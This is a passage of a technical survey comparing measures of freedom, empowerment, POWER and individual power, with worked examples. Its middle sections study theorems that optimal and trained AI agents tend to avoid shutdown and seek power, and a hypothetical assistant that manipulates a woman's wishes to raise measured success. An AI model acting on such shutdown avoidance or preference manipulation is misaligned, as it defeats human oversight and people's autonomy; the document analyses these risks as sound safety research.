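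Dekel and colleagues' result does not determine how likely each taste is, because the sum uses each taste's probability multiplied by the options' values under that taste. A likely but mild taste can therefore have the same effect as a rare but strong one. They suggest fixing the scale by including something whose value does not depend on taste, such as money. *Conditional Preference for Flexibility* (Sadowski, 2009) instead lets a person's choice of menu depend on information about observable events. In *Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013), the menu can vary with the observed situation. The 2013 paper's formula averages over situations, as contextual empowerment does, and then over the tastes the person might have in each.

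### Weighing options by their diversity

Another way to handle near-identical options is to measure how different the options are. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, proposed comparing menus by the range their options cover instead of by the number of options. Pattanaik and Xu (2000) proposed a rule that sorts a menu into the fewest possible groups of mutually similar options and counts the groups. The two colas and the juice would then count as two. But the grouping can be ambiguous. With three shades of blue, each neighbouring pair might look alike while the lightest and darkest look different. The rule would count two groups, but the middle shade could go in either.

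Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, gave each attribute a weight and defined the diversity of a set as the total weight of all attributes that at least one member has:

v(S) = Σ λ(A), summed over the attributes A found in S.

An attribute counts once, however many members of the set have it. Their examples are animal species, and their later handbook chapter, *Diversity*, compares a whale, a rhinoceros and a shark. If being a mammal is the only relevant attribute any two of these share, the whale and the shark together are worth the sum of their separate values, while the whale and the rhinoceros together are worth the sum of theirs minus the weight of "mammal".

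In the café example, suppose that being a cola has a weight of 4, each cola's flavour a weight of 1, and being a juice a weight of 5. Each drink alone is worth 5, so the no-choice axiom holds. The two colas together are worth 6, while cola A and juice are worth 10. If no options shared any attributes and each had the same total weight, the formula would reduce to counting options.

This formula is closely related to Kreps's. If we treat each attribute as a possible future taste, an option is worth the attribute's weight under that taste if it has the attribute, and 0 otherwise. The best option on the menu is worth that weight whenever at least one option has the attribute, so Kreps's sum equals the diversity of the menu. Conversely, any sum like Kreps's whose values are all 0 or more can be broken down into attributes. For example, if fish is worth 3 and steak 1 under some taste, they share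 an attribute with a weight of 1, and fish has another with a weight of 2. Nehring (1999) used the mathematics behind this correspondence to prove Kreps's theorem simply.

Kreps infers the numbers from a person's choices, while Nehring and Puppe let whoever uses the measure decide which attributes matter. This can be a large task, because any group of options might share an attribute. Ten options have 1,023 possible attributes but only 90 pairwise differences, counting each direction separately. Nehring and Puppe showed that the pairwise differences are enough if the attributes form a hierarchy, like a biological classification. They are not enough in general if, among three options, each pair shares an attribute that the third lacks.

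Measuring diversity does not by itself answer Sen's objection, because three terrible options can differ from one another as much as three good ones. The terrible set ranks lower only if the weights reflect how desirable the attributes are.

### What a reasonable person might want

In *Evaluating Choice* (1982), Peter Jones and Robert Sugden considered the preferences a reasonable person might have, rather than the chooser's actual preferences. Adding an option makes a choice more significant if a reasonable person might choose it over everything already on the menu. The option to teach would then count toward Jill's freedom, even if she is certain she wants to be an engineer, because a reasonable person in her position might prefer to teach.

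Whether this answers Sen's objection depends on how one turns the preferences into a ranking. Suppose all reasonable people rank the three good options in the same order, and likewise the three terrible ones. Counting the options that some reasonable person would choose from each menu gives both menus a score of 1, so the objection remains. Comparing the best option on each menu instead ranks the menu of good options higher.

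Foster describes a rule of this second kind, called effective freedom. A menu gives at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good according to every preference on a given list. If the list has only one preference, this is the traditional rule. If it has every possible preference, the rule can rank two menus only if one contains the other. For lists between these extremes, the rule can still leave menus unranked, such as one offering only fish and one offering only steak when some preferences favour fish and others steak.

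Kenneth Arrow proposed in 1995 to rank all menus of options by giving each possible preference a probability and averaging the value of a menu's best option across those preferences. Foster notes that this can reduce to counting the options if all orders of preference are equally likely. Counting therefore suits someone who knows nothing about what the chooser wants. However, equal probabilities depend on how one lists the possibilities. For example, adding another brand of cola to the menu would raise the probability that a cola is the chooser's favourite.

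Restricting the list to reasonable preferences avoids this but requires a judgement about what is reasonable. In a discussion of unfair processes of choice, Foster imagines a society that removes civil engineering from Jill's options because it considers the occupation inappropriate for women. If the same society decided which preferences were reasonable for her, it could conclude that she had lost nothing.

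### Empowerment compared with these rankings

Without noise, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes, so it ranks menus of these outcomes the same way counting does. Sen's objection therefore applies in full, since a menu of three terrible outcomes and a menu of three good ones both give 1.58 bits.

Empowerment handles duplicates and noise better than counting does. If a woman mistakes each cola for the other one time in five but always recognises juice, the colas alone give her 0.28 bits, as with the faulty relay, and all three drinks give

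log₂(1 + 2^0.28) ≈ 1.15 bits,

or about 2.2 effective options instead of 3. But if she can read the labels, all three drinks count in full, however little the difference between the colas matters to her.

The logarithm also matters when one averages over situations. Pattanaik and Xu's theorem only puts menus in order, and any increasing function of the number of options would represent that order equally well. These functions can disagree once they are averaged. If one job offers a single option on half of all days and sixteen on the others, while another always offers five, the first job has the higher average number of options (8.5 against 5) but the lower average empowerment (2 bits against 2.32). The axioms do not determine which average to use.

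The choice of sensor can partly answer Sen's objection. If the sensor gives the same reading, "disaster", for all three terrible outcomes, they provide 0 bits of empowerment, while the good ones still provide 1.58. But this builds a judgement about what is good into a measure designed to avoid such judgements. An agent with a single action also has 0 bits whatever the sensor reads, so empowerment always satisfies the no-choice axiom and is the same for a person whose only option is terrible as for one whose only option is excellent. Distinguishing between them requires some account of what the person might want, such as an average over possible reward functions.

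## Power as average success over many possible goals

A reward function can represent a goal by giving every state a number for how good it is to be there. An agent that could do well under many different reward functions has power in an everyday sense. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a measure called POWER in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021.

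The calculation draws a reward function R from a probability distribution D, assumes that the agent then acts as well as possible for R, and averages the result over all the draws:

POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)].

- **γ**, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much later rewards count. A reward t steps ahead has a weight of γ to the power t.
- **V*_R(s, γ)** is the optimal value, the largest weighted sum of rewards that the agent can expect when it starts from state s.
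- **R(s)** is the reward for the present state. The formula subtracts it because the agent has no control over where it already is.
- **(1 − γ)/γ** turns the remaining sum into a weighted average, because the weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on add up to γ/(1 − γ).
- **E** is the average over reward functions drawn from D.

POWER is therefore the average reward per future step that an optimal agent can expect before anyone knows its goal.

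### Counting rooms in bits and in rewards

Suppose a woman's next step takes her into one of k rooms, where she will stay for good. Under D, each room's reward is independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and she picks the room with the highest reward. The chance that all k rewards are below x is x^k, so the highest reward averages k/(k + 1). She receives the same reward at every future step, so γ makes no difference here.

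| Rooms she can choose from | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2 bits | 0.80 |
| 8 | 3 bits | 0.89 |
| 16 | 4 bits | 0.94 |

With no choice, POWER is 0.50, because a random room is worth half the maximum on average. Each doubling of the number of rooms adds one bit of empowerment but a smaller increase in POWER than the last, because someone choosing among sixteen rooms usually has a very good one already.

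Both measures rise with k, but averaging them over situations can produce different rankings. In the earlier example, one job offers a single option on half of all days and the other always offers five. If the first offers 64 options on its other days, it has the higher average empowerment (3 bits against 2.32) but the lower average POWER (0.74 against 0.83). Its average POWER stays below 0.75 however many options it offers on those days.

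Noise also affects the two measures differently. With the relay that obeys the switch four times out of five, the woman gets the better of two lasting outcomes 80 per cent of the time, so her POWER is 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.60. That is 60 per cent of the way from a dead switch (0.50) to a perfect one (0.67). Her empowerment is 0.28 bits, which is 28 per cent of the way from a dead switch (0 bits) to a perfect one (1 bit).

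The discount rate γ affects POWER roughly as the horizon affects empowerment. In the house where the landing leads to three cupboards and the passage leads through a hall to eight rooms, the landing has a POWER of 0.80 at any discount rate, because the woman can reach the best of its four places in one step and stay there. When γ is close to 0, only the next step counts, and the passage has a POWER of about 0.67. As γ approaches 1, the passage's POWER rises towards 10/11, or about 0.91, and overtakes the landing's.

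### Turner and colleagues on empowerment

In an appendix to the paper, Turner and colleagues compare POWER with empowerment and argue that POWER gives more intuitive answers. They object that empowerment's horizon is an arbitrary choice that ignores the agent's own discount rate. They also give an example in which empowerment alternates between values for even and odd horizons and never converges, while POWER always converges as γ approaches 1. This favours POWER if the agent has a known discount rate, but someone who knows neither the agent's goals nor its discount rate has to choose γ as arbitrarily as the horizon.

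They also object to how empowerment handles choices that build on one another. Suppose a woman will have one of two dinners tonight and see one of two films tomorrow. In one house each dinner comes with a fixed film, and in the other she can choose the two separately. Her empowerment is 1 bit in both houses, whether the state is measured tonight or tomorrow. But she can always have both the better dinner and the better film only in the second house. If the two evenings count equally and nothing else matters, her average success is 0.67 there and 0.62 in the first house.

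This objection applies to the formula that counts only the endpoint. If we count whole courses of events instead, the second house offers four and the first offers two, so empowerment is 2 bits in the second house and 1 bit in the first. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment could be adjusted this way, but they consider POWER more natural because it already uses optimal value.

### How the distribution decides the ranking

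Suppose a staircase leads to three attics and a door leads to two gardens, and the woman will stay permanently in whichever place she picks. If each place's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the staircase has a POWER of 0.75 and the door 0.67. Now suppose people seldom want to live in an attic, so attic rewards are uniform from 0 to 0.5. The staircase's POWER falls to 0.375 and the door's stays at 0.67, which reverses the ranking. Empowerment is still 1.58 bits for the staircase and 1 bit for the door.

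D therefore weights goals the way p(c) weights situations. Just as the traveller had to know how common doors were to rank the key and the boat, we need some view of what the woman might want to rank the staircase and the door by POWER. Turner and colleagues point out that if D puts all its weight on the goal of being in a dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER of any state.

A distribution that treats all states alike has the same weakness as a broad prior over situations, because the results depend on how one divides up the world. If a designer lists four corners of each garden as separate states with independent rewards, the door leads to eight outcomes and its POWER rises to 0.89. However, D can represent similarity between outcomes. If two colas always get the same reward, having both adds nothing, so a menu of two colas and a juice has a POWER of 0.67 instead of 0.75. Kreps's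 formula handles duplicates in the same way, with tastes in place of reward functions.

Even if we agree that no outcome deserves special treatment, that does not settle the ranking. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, shows this with two situations. In the first, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the rest equally likely. In the second, it can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. With four outcomes, the average success is as follows:

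| What the agent wants | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Independent values, uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

An agent that is easy to please mainly needs protection from the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please needs help towards the one good outcome. Each row treats the four outcomes alike, yet the first two rows give opposite rankings and the third gives a tie. Tarsney generalises this into a theorem that no complete ranking of situations can guarantee, for every distribution that treats outcomes alike, that an agent is at least as likely to prefer the higher-ranked of two situations as the lower-ranked one. Empowerment gives a complete ranking, so it cannot always meet this condition. In this example, empowerment is 0.42 bits for ruling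 out an outcome and 0.21 bits for favouring one, so hard-to-please agents prefer the situation with about half the empowerment.

### When optimal agents keep their options open

Turner and colleagues use POWER to study instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Their theorems describe when most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

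The paper defines "most" using orbits. An orbit is the set of all reward functions that can be made from one reward function by shuffling which states get which rewards. A comparison holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions satisfy it as satisfy its reverse, leaving out ties.

The main theorem is about agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, which is the case γ = 1. For such an agent, only the long-run pattern matters, such as staying in one room or going back and forth between two. Let X and Y be two sets of patterns that the agent could end up in. The theorem has two conditions:

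1. **Symmetry:** swapping certain states in pairs turns Y into all or part of X.
2. **Separation:** the patterns in X and Y share no states with any other pattern that could be uniquely best.

Under these conditions, most reward functions make it optimal to end up in X at least as readily as in Y. If X also contains a pattern with no counterpart in Y, and that pattern is uniquely best for some reward function, then X has a strict majority in some families of reward functions.

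The attics and gardens show why this works. If a reward function makes one of the two gardens the best place, swapping the gardens' rewards with those of two attics makes an attic the best place. When the same two attics are always used, different reward functions stay different after the swap, so each one that favours the gardens has its own partner that favours the attics. The reward functions that make the third attic best are additional ones that favour the attics, because the swap leaves that attic's reward unchanged. There are 120 ways to assign five different rewards to the five places, of which 72 favour the attics and 48 the gardens.

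Another result in the paper holds at every discount rate but requires a stricter symmetry. The futures available after one action must contain a copy of those available after the other, including every state the agent passes through.

Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can never leave, so fewer reward functions tend to favor it than favor staying on. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man. In one position, the player dies by going left but can reach thousands of long-run patterns by going elsewhere. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal not to go left, even though most of them don't resemble the game's score.

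In some environments, seeking POWER is optimal for only a minority of goals. In another of the paper's examples, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with 2/3. With independent uniform rewards and γ close to 1, going north is optimal for only a third of reward functions. From the northern state, an agent can still reach everything it could from the north-eastern one, but going north first is a detour if it wants one of those things.

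### From optimal agents to trained ones

The theorems count reward functions without weighting them by how likely anyone is to use them. Turner and colleagues note that designers try to specify good reward functions, so some reward functions in a family are much more likely than others. They also caution that trained agents are rarely optimal, that agents can seldom see the full state in real tasks, and that their results do not prove that a superintelligent system would seek power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones.

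Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, point out that an agent may not learn to pursue the reward it was trained on, and that training shapes its goals instead of drawing them at random. They therefore consider only goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent could have learned to reach either one. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

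Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Suppose shutting down is optimal for some goal that fits the training. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent could visit repeatedly makes carrying on optimal, because the agent collects the shutdown reward only once. If there are n such states, there are n such swaps, so carrying on is better for at least n goals for each goal where shutdown is better. With nine such states, carrying on is better for at least 90 per cent of the goals where the two options are not equally good.

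The proof assumes that the agent learns a goal, that this goal is a random draw from those that fit its training, that no reward is negative, and that the agent cares enough about the future. It also assumes that the agent cannot get from the new situation to any state it visited in training. The result depends heavily on this last assumption, because it means that the training rewards place no limits on the rewards ahead. This largely restores the ignorance about goals that training was supposed to remove. If an agent instead applies what it learned to value in old states to similar new ones, the swaps may turn likely goals into very unlikely ones.

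Philosophers have raised broader doubts, which Tarsney summarises. David Thorstad argued in 2024 that theorems of this kind give little support to worries about catastrophe. Dmitri Gallow argued in the same year that some means are useful for most goals, but that power is not clearly one of them. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. An agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to prefer a situation that offers all the options of another and more. But real choices usually close some options while opening others, and then the agent's preference depends on its goals. He expects the claim to be most predictive for agents with a real chance of near-total control, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal.

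### Options nobody wants and outcomes nobody can aim at

POWER was meant to describe what agents might do, but a similar average can measure how good a person's options are. *Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* (2023), a short report from a research competition on preserving human agency, arrives at this measure through two objections to counting reachable states.

First, a count gives full credit to options nobody wants. A million new ways to make oneself suffer would not empower anyone, nor would countless ways to rearrange the sand in a desert. Sen raised this objection to counting terrible options, and the added worry is that a machine rewarded for the count could easily produce such options.

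The second objection is that some reachable outcomes are impossible to aim at. A person with a Rubik's cube could in principle reach any arrangement, but may not know how. Someone who could nudge three stars orbiting one another could cause many different distant futures without being able to predict which nudge would lead to which future.

The report proposes to measure whether people can achieve what they set out to do. Each possible goal is a utility function U, which scores outcomes, and p(U) is the probability that the person will turn out to have that goal. The measure is the expected success,

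Σ p(U) E[U | the person pursues U], summed over the possible goals.

Unwanted options add nothing to a person's power because no likely goal involves them. Outcomes that the person cannot aim at add little, since trying for them seldom works. Near misses count partially if U gives them a high score.

This differs from choosing the outcome with the best average score. Suppose a woman is equally likely to want a concert or a hike, each worth 1 if she wants it and 0 if she doesn't, while a film is worth 0.6 either way. The film is best if she must decide now, since the concert and the hike each average 0.5. But if she will know which she wants by the weekend, keeping both of them available is worth 1.

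The report illustrates this with a version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get a box stuck. Each box must go on a target of its own colour, but the colour of some boxes is hidden for the first two steps. A small agent learned to wait until it saw the colour of these boxes before pushing them.

In a second puzzle, which the report's author played by hand, a helper has five steps to free a box for a person. It can push the box up into a large room, where the person could then put it in 8 different positions, or to the right, into a corridor, where she could put it in only 2 or 3. The person wants the box on a target in the corridor, and nobody can get it there from the large room. A helper that counted positions would push the box up, while one that maximised expected success would push it to the right, so the two objectives can conflict. Which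 push gives the higher expected success depends on p(U). If the person were more likely to want the box somewhere in the large room, and could put it wherever she wanted in either place, pushing it up would be better.

Channel capacity avoids the objection about the stars if the calculation includes the agent's uncertainty. When small errors in the starting positions matter more than the nudges, every nudge leads to the same wide spread of futures, so capacity is close to 0.

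The Rubik's cube is harder to deal with because its mechanism has no noise. With a long enough horizon, a beginner's empowerment is about 65 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of arrangements. POWER has the same problem because it assumes optimal play. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that, by their definition, anyone who can buy a lottery ticket has the power to win, and they offer a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows.

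Modelling the noise does nothing about unwanted options, so a million reliable and distinguishable ways to suffer are still worth about 20 bits.

### When the machine can change what people want

Expected success depends on p(U), which a machine that maximises expected success may be able to influence. Suppose a woman wants to travel, and her assistant can arrange the trip she wants only half the time. If the assistant persuades her to want an evening at home instead, it can satisfy her every time, and her expected success rises from 0.5 to 1. Empowerment cannot be manipulated in this way because it does not include probabilities of goals.

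Fixing the distribution in advance would remove the incentive, but the measure would then ignore any genuine change of mind. *Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* considers asking what people would have wanted if the machine had never existed, and judges this infeasible. For now, it recommends a wide range of possible goals with fairly even probabilities. People could perhaps submit these goals themselves, though they might misstate them to gain influence. The paper also suggests limiting how fast p(U) may change, for example to a set number of bits per year. This would slow manipulation, but it would equally slow the response to people who change their minds on their own.

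## Power as the ability to attain goals

Expected success depends on how likely a person is to have each goal, and a machine may be able to manipulate those probabilities. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes a measure called individual power that does not use them. It starts from a list of goals that a person might have and combines her chances of attaining each one, if she pursued it, into a single figure in bits. Every goal on the list counts equally, however unlikely anyone is to have it.

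A goal in this theory is a set of states in which the person has what she wants. For example, the goal "the lamp is on" is the set of all states in which the lamp is on. A state is either in the set or outside it, so almost reaching a goal counts as not reaching it.

### From single goals to a figure in bits

Goal-attainment capability, written C(s, g), is the probability that a person in state s reaches goal g if she pursues it, discounted for delay. The calculation has three cases:

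- C(s, g) = 1 if s already belongs to the goal.
- C(s, g) = 0 if s is a final state outside the goal.
- C(s, g) = γ E[C(s′, g)] otherwise, where E is the average over the next state s′ when she pursues g, and γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1.

Suppose a woman wants to get home, two buses are still to come, and each has room for her 80 per cent of the time. With γ = 0.9, her capability when only the last bus remains is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Before the first bus, it is 0.9 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.72) ≈ 0.85.

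Individual power adds up the capabilities over the list of goals, after raising each to a power ζ:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ, summed over the goals g.

If she can attain k goals with certainty and no others, her individual power is log₂ k bits, the same as her empowerment. The exponent ζ matters when success is uncertain, because a higher exponent shrinks probabilities between 0 and 1. Suppose a panel has four coloured lamps and two buttons. The first button lights either red or green at random, and the second lights either blue or yellow at random. She can get any given colour with probability 0.5, so her individual power is log₂(4 × 0.5) = 1 bit with ζ = 1 and log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits with ζ = 2. A switch that reliably turns one lamp on or off gives 1 bit with either exponent.

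The table compares the measures on cases like these. In every row except the first, one goal is to have the lamp on after one action, and the other is to have it off after one action. The comparison leaves out delay and assumes that she always takes the best action for her goal.

| Situation | Chance of each goal | Individual power, ζ = 1 | Individual power, ζ = 2 | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
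| Four lamps, two random buttons | 0.5 (four goals) | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Sound switch | 1 and 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Relay that obeys 80% of the time | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.68 bits | 0.36 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Relay that obeys 60% of the time | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.26 bits | −0.47 bits | 0.03 bits |
| Blown fuse, lamp always off | 0 and 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Lamp on or off at random | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 bits | −1 bit | 0 bits |

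Heitzig and Potham rule out negative values by requiring every state, including the present one, to belong to at least one goal, so that some goal always has a capability of 1. They drop this requirement when they compare their measure with empowerment, and the table also leaves it out.

With ζ = 1, dividing the sum by the number of goals gives the average chance of success. For a fixed list of goals, individual power then ranks situations exactly as expected success does when all goals are equally likely. Leaving out the probabilities therefore amounts to making them equal, and the result depends on which goals are listed, just as a broad prior depends on its categories.

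### What the axioms force

Heitzig and Potham start with six conditions on capability. Among other things, capability must be 0 only for goals that the person never reaches, and before a goal is reached it must depend only on how capable she will be in the next state. These conditions narrow the formula to an average of next-step capabilities, possibly transformed before and after averaging, but they don't determine the transformations. Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest ones that meet the conditions and describe this as a pragmatic choice.

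The formula for individual power follows from seven further conditions, which do their work in stages.

1. Only the capabilities matter, not which goals they belong to. Power changes continuously and rises with every capability. If two situations give the same capability for some goal, that goal has no effect on which situation ranks higher. Power must then be an increasing function of a sum Σ f(C).
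2. Adding a goal that she cannot reach changes nothing, so f(0) = 0.
3. Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power. The function f must then curve upwards.
4. Multiplying all capabilities by the same discount leaves the ranking of situations unchanged. The only functions f that still fit are powers, C^ζ with ζ above 1, up to a constant factor.
5. When two independent situations are combined and each goal is a pair of goals, one from each, their powers add up. This forces the logarithm.

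The fourth stage excludes many functions that look reasonable. One example is f(x) = (x² + x⁴)/2, which also curves upwards. A single goal that is certain to be attained scores 1, while three goals, each with a capability of 0.65, score 0.90 in total. If a delay halves every capability, the single goal scores 0.16 and the three score 0.18 in total, so the ranking reverses.

For example, in the house where the woman chooses her dinner and her film separately, she has 2 bits, one for each choice. When success is uncertain, the probabilities of attaining independent goals multiply, so the sum over pairs of goals is a product of two sums, and the logarithm of that product is the sum of their logarithms.

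The formula came before the axioms. Heitzig and Potham (2025) had already used it in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, where they called the choice of the logarithm somewhat arbitrary. This is a reason to judge each axiom by its consequences, though it doesn't weaken the proof.

The first group of conditions resembles the axioms of Pattanaik and Xu and also leads to counting. When every goal is either certain or impossible, individual power is the logarithm of the number of attainable goals. If "cola A", "cola B" and "juice" are separate goals, two nearly identical colas therefore give as much power as a cola and a juice. Listing only "a cola" and "a juice" as goals fixes this, because the two colas then give 0 bits, while a cola and a juice give 1 bit. The sum inside the logarithm is then Nehring and Puppe's diversity measure, with goals as attributes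 of equal weight. Sen's objection also has to be addressed through the choice of goals, because three terrible outcomes count in full if they are listed.

The third condition is the most open to dispute. Heitzig and Potham support it with the intuition that a choice between two certain outcomes gives more power than a choice between two coin tosses. But it also implies that, with ζ = 2, a woman whose switch works 60 per cent of the time has less power than a woman with a blown fuse. Her switch must work more than about 71 per cent of the time (1/√2) for her to have more power. Requiring every state to belong to a goal doesn't prevent this if the present state has a goal of its own, because that adds 1 to both sums. Empowerment, POWER and individual power with ζ = 1 all rank the unreliable switch above the blown fuse.

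The axioms require ζ to be greater than 1 but don't fix its value. The main argument for ζ = 2 is symmetry. A person who can bring about any of k possible outcomes has log₂ k bits of power. If the same outcome occurs whatever she does, she has 0 bits. If all k outcomes are equally likely whatever she does, the formula gives (1 − ζ) log₂ k. Heitzig and Potham interpret this last case as nature having all the power, and they think its value should be as far below 0 as the first case's is above it, which requires ζ = 2. This argument appeals to elegance and doesn't show that people would trade an unreliable switch for a blown fuse.

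### Comparison with channel capacity

Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power is at least as high as empowerment in a one-step choice when each outcome is a goal, ζ = 1, delay is ignored, and the person always takes the action most likely to attain her goal.

To see why, let Z be the sum, over all outcomes, of the highest probability that any action gives each outcome. Individual power is then log₂ Z. Dividing those highest probabilities by Z gives a probability distribution q. No action gives any outcome more than Z times its probability under q, so each action's outcome distribution diverges from q by at most log₂ Z. The identity behind the test for new actions holds for any reference distribution, so mutual information is at most the actions' average divergence from q. Mutual information is therefore at most log₂ Z for all action probabilities, and so is its maximum.

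The quantity log₂ Z also arose separately in computer security. In *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) study how much a visible signal, such as the timing of keystrokes, reveals about a secret. Their measure, maximal leakage, is the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing the signal can raise an eavesdropper's chance of guessing something about the secret. *Lower Bounds on the Bayesian Risk via Information Measures* (2023) restates their formula, which is log₂ Z with the secret in place of the action and the signal in place of the outcome. Issa and colleagues also found that maximal leakage is never below mutual information, which independently supports the same inequality.

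For larger ζ, individual power is an upper bound on something smaller than empowerment:

max [ I(A; S) − (ζ − 1) H(S | A) ], with the maximum over all action probabilities.

The second term penalises outcomes that stay uncertain once the action is known. With the four lamps and ζ = 2, the expression gives 1 − 1 = 0 bits, which equals the individual power. The penalty can make individual power with ζ = 2 lower than empowerment even for someone who acts perfectly, as it does for the relay that responds correctly 60 per cent of the time.

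The inequality also fails, even with ζ = 1, for a person who doesn't act optimally. If a woman has a working switch but flips it the wrong way one time in five, she attains each goal 80 per cent of the time. Her individual power is 0.68 bits, but her empowerment is still 1 bit, because the channel runs from the switch to the lamp and her mistakes happen before that channel begins.

Heitzig and Potham use this sensitivity to mistakes to work out how many options a person can handle. Suppose she sees k options, each of which attains a different goal, and is e^β times as likely to take the one she wants as any particular other one. The parameter β describes how reliably she chooses. She gets what she wants with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), and individual power is highest at about

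k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

The table uses e^β = 9.

| Options | Chance of getting what she wants | Individual power, ζ = 1 | Individual power, ζ = 2 | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.85 bits | 0.70 bits | 1 bit |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.58 bits | 1.17 bits | 2 bits |
| 8 | 0.56 | 2.17 bits | 1.34 bits | 3 bits |
| 16 | 0.38 | 2.58 bits | 1.17 bits | 4 bits |
| 64 | 0.13 | 3.00 bits | 0 bits | 6 bits |

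With ζ = 2, eight options are best, and 64 give no more power than having no choice. With ζ = 1, adding options always increases individual power, though it never exceeds log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. The conclusion that people can have too many options therefore depends on the preference for reliability as well as on their mistakes.

### Goal revelation and the chain of bounds

The comparison so far covers only a single step. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, a preprint by Jaime Ruiz-Serra, Tomáš Gavenčiak and Heitzig dated 4 November 2026, connects the two measures over several steps through a third quantity, goal revelation. This is the mutual information between the goal a person pursues and the resulting course of events, or how much an observer could learn about her goal by watching what happens. With N equally likely goals,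 it is at most log₂ N bits, and it is 0 if she behaves the same way whatever she wants.

The preprint is new, and its authors state that language models drafted the text, did the mathematical derivations and wrote the code, while one author directed the work and revised the prose. They used other model instances to check for errors, and they take full responsibility for the result. The main theorem combines standard results from information theory, and its two counterexamples are small enough to check by hand. Recalculating the figures given below for both counterexamples produces the printed values.

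The theorem puts four quantities in order:

floor B ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment.

The lower bound is calculated from individual power. Empowerment here is the closed-loop version, which is based on directed information and counts the whole course of events. The directed information is the amount of information that flows from a person's actions to the course of events while she pursues her goals.

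The lower bound comes from imagining an observer who tries to guess the goal. The assumptions are that all N goals are equally likely, that no course of events satisfies more than one of them, and that none is satisfied at the start.

1. The observer watches what happens. If it satisfies one of the goals, he guesses that goal. If it satisfies none, he names a goal fixed in advance.
2. When the person pursues g, his guess is right at least as often as she attains g. That is at least C(g), since discounting only lowers C.
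3. Averaged over the goals, he is right with probability at least Σ C/N. This is no less than Σ C^ζ/N, because raising a number between 0 and 1 to a power of 1 or more never increases it. The last sum equals 2^I/N, where I is individual power.
4. He is therefore wrong with probability at most P = 1 − 2^I/N.
5. Someone who knows his guess needs at most H(P) bits, on average, to learn whether it is right. When it is wrong, they need at most log₂(N − 1) bits more to learn which other goal she had. This is Fano's inequality, and it limits the uncertainty that remains about her goal.

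Subtracting that limit from the uncertainty at the start gives the floor:

B = log₂ N − H(P) − P log₂(N − 1).

If P is above (N − 1)/N, which means that the bound is no better than a random guess, B is 0 instead.

The middle inequality holds because a person's goal can influence events only through her actions, so events cannot contain more information about the goal than her actions transmit to them. Massey proved the version that allows for feedback. The last inequality holds because empowerment is a maximum over possible ways of acting, which include her actual behaviour.

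On the panel with four lamps, a woman who wants red and one who wants green both press the first button, so an observer can tell which button a woman pressed but not which of its two colours she wanted. Goal revelation, directed information and empowerment are all 1 bit, although identifying one of four goals would take 2. The floor is 0.21 bits with ζ = 1 and 0 with ζ = 2. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call the loss of information aliasing when, as here, different goals lead to the same behaviour. Another kind of loss, ambiguity, occurs when different behaviours lead to the same events.

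The theorem shows that the guaranteed minimum of goal revelation can't exceed empowerment. Individual power itself can, as the one-step comparison showed. Raising individual power raises this minimum, which reaches log₂ N when every goal is certain to be attained, but the situation with the highest individual power doesn't necessarily have the highest goal revelation.

### Nine bits of empowerment and no attainable goal

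The inequalities in the chain hold in only one direction. An agent can have high empowerment and still be unable to attain any goal on the list, as the first counterexample shows.

Suppose a woman stands in a hall with four doors, each leading to a room that she can't leave. Her four possible goals are to be in the first, second, third or fourth room. The hall also has a board with seven toggles. She has three steps, and at each one she can flip a toggle, try a door or wait. A robot decides whether the board works or the doors do.

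If the board works and the doors are locked, she has eight distinguishable actions at each step (seven flips and waiting). Three steps allow 8³ = 512 possible courses of events, which gives 9 bits of empowerment. But she can't attain any of her goals. When she pursues one, she tries a door and nothing happens, so goal revelation is also 0.

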